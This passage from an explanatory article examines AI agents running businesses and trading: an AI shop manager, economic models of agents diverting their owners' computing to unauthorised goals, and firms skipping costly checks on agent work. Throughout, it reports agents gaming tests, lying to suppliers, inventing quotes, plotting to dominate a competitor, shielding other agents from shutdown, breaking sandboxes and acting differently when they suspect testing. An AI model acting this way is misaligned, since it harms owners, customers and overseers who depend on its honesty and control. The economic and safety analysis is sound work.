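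Luna's staff seem to have benefited more than the company did. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop, and responded to 27 late arrivals with remarks like "no worries". One of its three employees called it "probably the most lenient boss I have ever had". But it was also careless with them, posting one person's salary where colleagues could read it and sending messages late at night and at weekends. Employees at Anthropic also got more than an AI's owner had planned to give, by talking the AI that ran a shop in their offices into steep discounts.

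Luna could also be strict. According to Forbes BiH's *Tri godine i budžet od 100.000 dolara*, it saw on the security cameras that an employee was using a phone, and it updated the staff rules. The staff have no right to its leniency, and a new instruction or a different model could end it at any time. For now, researchers at Andon Labs read its messages, and it depends on its staff for all physical work. Another owner might use the same cameras and manager to get as much work as possible out of people who have no other job to go to.

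### Agents that divert their owner's resources

In all these cases, somebody had told the agent to make money or get a good deal. An agent can also use its owner's resources for its own ends. For example, a coding agent might use computing power to pass a test without solving the problem the test was meant to check. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy where every firm has such an agent.

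Each agent divides a fixed amount of computing between useful work and an unauthorised task. It values its firm's profit, but also a score it gets from the unauthorised task, which is worth nothing to the owner. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses the computing. The more that all the agents divert, the likelier a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income. An agent diverts computing until

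m × Π′ = ψ/(b₀ + b).

On the left, Π′ is the profit from one more unit of useful work and m is the share of profit expected to survive. The right side is the gain in score from diverting one more unit when the agent already diverts b. ψ measures how much the agent cares about the score, and b₀ affects how quickly extra diversion stops adding to the score.

When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer employees and wages fall. This makes each remaining unit of useful work more profitable, which encourages agents to do more of it. But diversion also makes disaster more likely, and a disaster destroys profits without changing the score, so useful work becomes less attractive. In an example with invented numbers, each agent has 100 units of computing, output grows with the square root of useful computing, ψ is 110 and b₀ is 100.

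| Units each agent diverts | Profit from one more useful unit | Share of profit expected to survive | Agent's reward for useful work | Agent's reward for diverting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.06 | 95% | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| 45 | 1.28 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 60 | 1.50 | 46% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70 | 1.73 | 45% | 0.78 | 0.65 |

If agents divert 20 units, useful work is more rewarding than diverting, so they return to 10. If they divert 45, diverting is more rewarding, so they continue to 60 and stop there. The same economy can therefore settle at either 10 or 60. At 60, output is a third lower than at 10, and people have about 31% as much after counting the expected loss.

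The example produces the bad outcome only if more than half of all income is at risk. Market discipline also works partly by cutting wages, so employees help pay for keeping agents honest. If every firm spends more on checking its agents, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which undoes some of the benefit. Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can still make people better off.

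To see which outcome is more likely, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central answers imply a single outcome with little diversion "for now", but their pessimistic ones imply much larger losses. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory, and the evidence is weak. Nobody has measured how much a deployed agent values a score compared with its firm's profit, and AI models' estimates of this aren't obviously reliable.

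### When checking costs more than doing

Diversion would be less of a problem if people could see it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people will see less and less of it, because AI makes work cheaper while checking still takes human time. People took up chatbots and image generators early partly because anyone can judge the result in seconds. A year of an agent's supply chain decisions is much harder to judge. The paper calls work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "runaway risk zone".

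Suppose a firm's AI agent does a job worth 100 to a customer. The job costs 5 to do and 40 to check. A bad result is worth nothing and does 600 of damage, of which the firm bears 50. It looks the same as a good result, so the customer pays 100 for it unless the firm checks it and throws it out.

| Average gain per job | One job in ten is bad | One job in five is bad |
|---|---|---|
| To the firm, if it checks | 45 | 35 |
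| To the firm, if it doesn't check | 90 | 85 |
| To everyone together, if it doesn't check | 25 | −45 |

In both cases the firm makes more by not checking. In this example, unchecked agents do more damage than good once about 14% of jobs are bad, yet the firm still makes a healthy profit when one job in five is bad. The firm would decide differently if it had to pay for all the damage and refund its customers, and Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that do something like this. They doubt that firms could solve the problem by having AI check AI, because the checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks.

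Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by first doing its simple parts, which AI takes over. Experienced staff also record what they know in data that trains their replacements. This seems right for auditing or law, where juniors have long learned by doing routine work. But they also expect AI to give people better ways to practise.

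The firm gains from unchecked work here. The agent may gain too, in that it gets a high score for work its owner would reject on inspection, but the model applies whether or not the agent wants anything.

### Is any of it exploitation?

None of the experiments clearly meets Wright's definition of exploitation. Someone with a Haiku agent loses a few dollars on a bike, but nobody is living off their labour. They might not count as exploited under Roemer's withdrawal test either. If they left with a fair share of the better agents, they would get better prices but have half as many people to trade with.

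Fable 5's plan for its competitor comes closest to Vrousalis's definition of exploitation as domination for self-enrichment. The plan was to make the other business depend on the model, which could then dictate prices. But the money was for an account that the model's testers had told it to fill. The model chose how to pursue that goal, much like a salesman who cheats customers to meet his employer's target and may deserve blame even though the employer gets the money.

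The right response depends on whether the user or the agent gains. If the user gains, fining the user will usually help, and a user who wants honest dealing can pick a different model or change the instruction. Neither works as well on an agent with aims of its own, because the user is among its victims. Diversion fits the case of an agent with aims of its own better than the cartels do. It looks more like embezzlement than exploitation, since the agent takes its owner's computing and the owner would normally be the stronger party. It would become closer to exploitation if owners couldn't run their firms without the agent and had to put up with whatever it took.

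The models that protected other AI agents from shutdown also acted on aims nobody had given them, but none of them gained wealth by doing so.

### What carries over to stronger systems

A superintelligence could take nearly all the gain from every trade by bargaining better, and people would still be no worse off than if they hadn't traded. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $70 for a bike that its owner would rather keep than sell for under $30. However skilled the buyer's agent is, the owner gets at least $30, though an even split would give them $50. People lose that protection if the agent deceives them about what they are buying, or controls their alternatives so that refusing leaves them worse off. Models have already tried both in simulation. So the price gap between Opus and Haiku is less worrying for the long run than the invented quotes and the plan to take over a competitor's supply.

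The agents' failure to make money is little reassurance, because newer models are doing better. In the vending simulation, Grok 4.3 finished with $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537, though a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000. Real businesses are harder to run, but a system that could run one well would have far more chances to gain at somebody's expense, whether for its owner or for itself.

Their good behaviour is also hard to extrapolate. Opus 5.5 refused to collude, which shows that a developer can remove a particular kind of misconduct from one version to the next, but it still lied to suppliers, which shows that similar kinds may remain. The models also increasingly suspect that somebody is testing them. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more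 often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says it makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A simulation could overstate misconduct if a model cheats only because it thinks it is playing a game, or understate it if a model behaves only because it thinks people are watching. Trials with real money reduce this problem, but researchers can afford to run them only with small sums, and a system that meant to take a great deal would have little reason to take $300 first.
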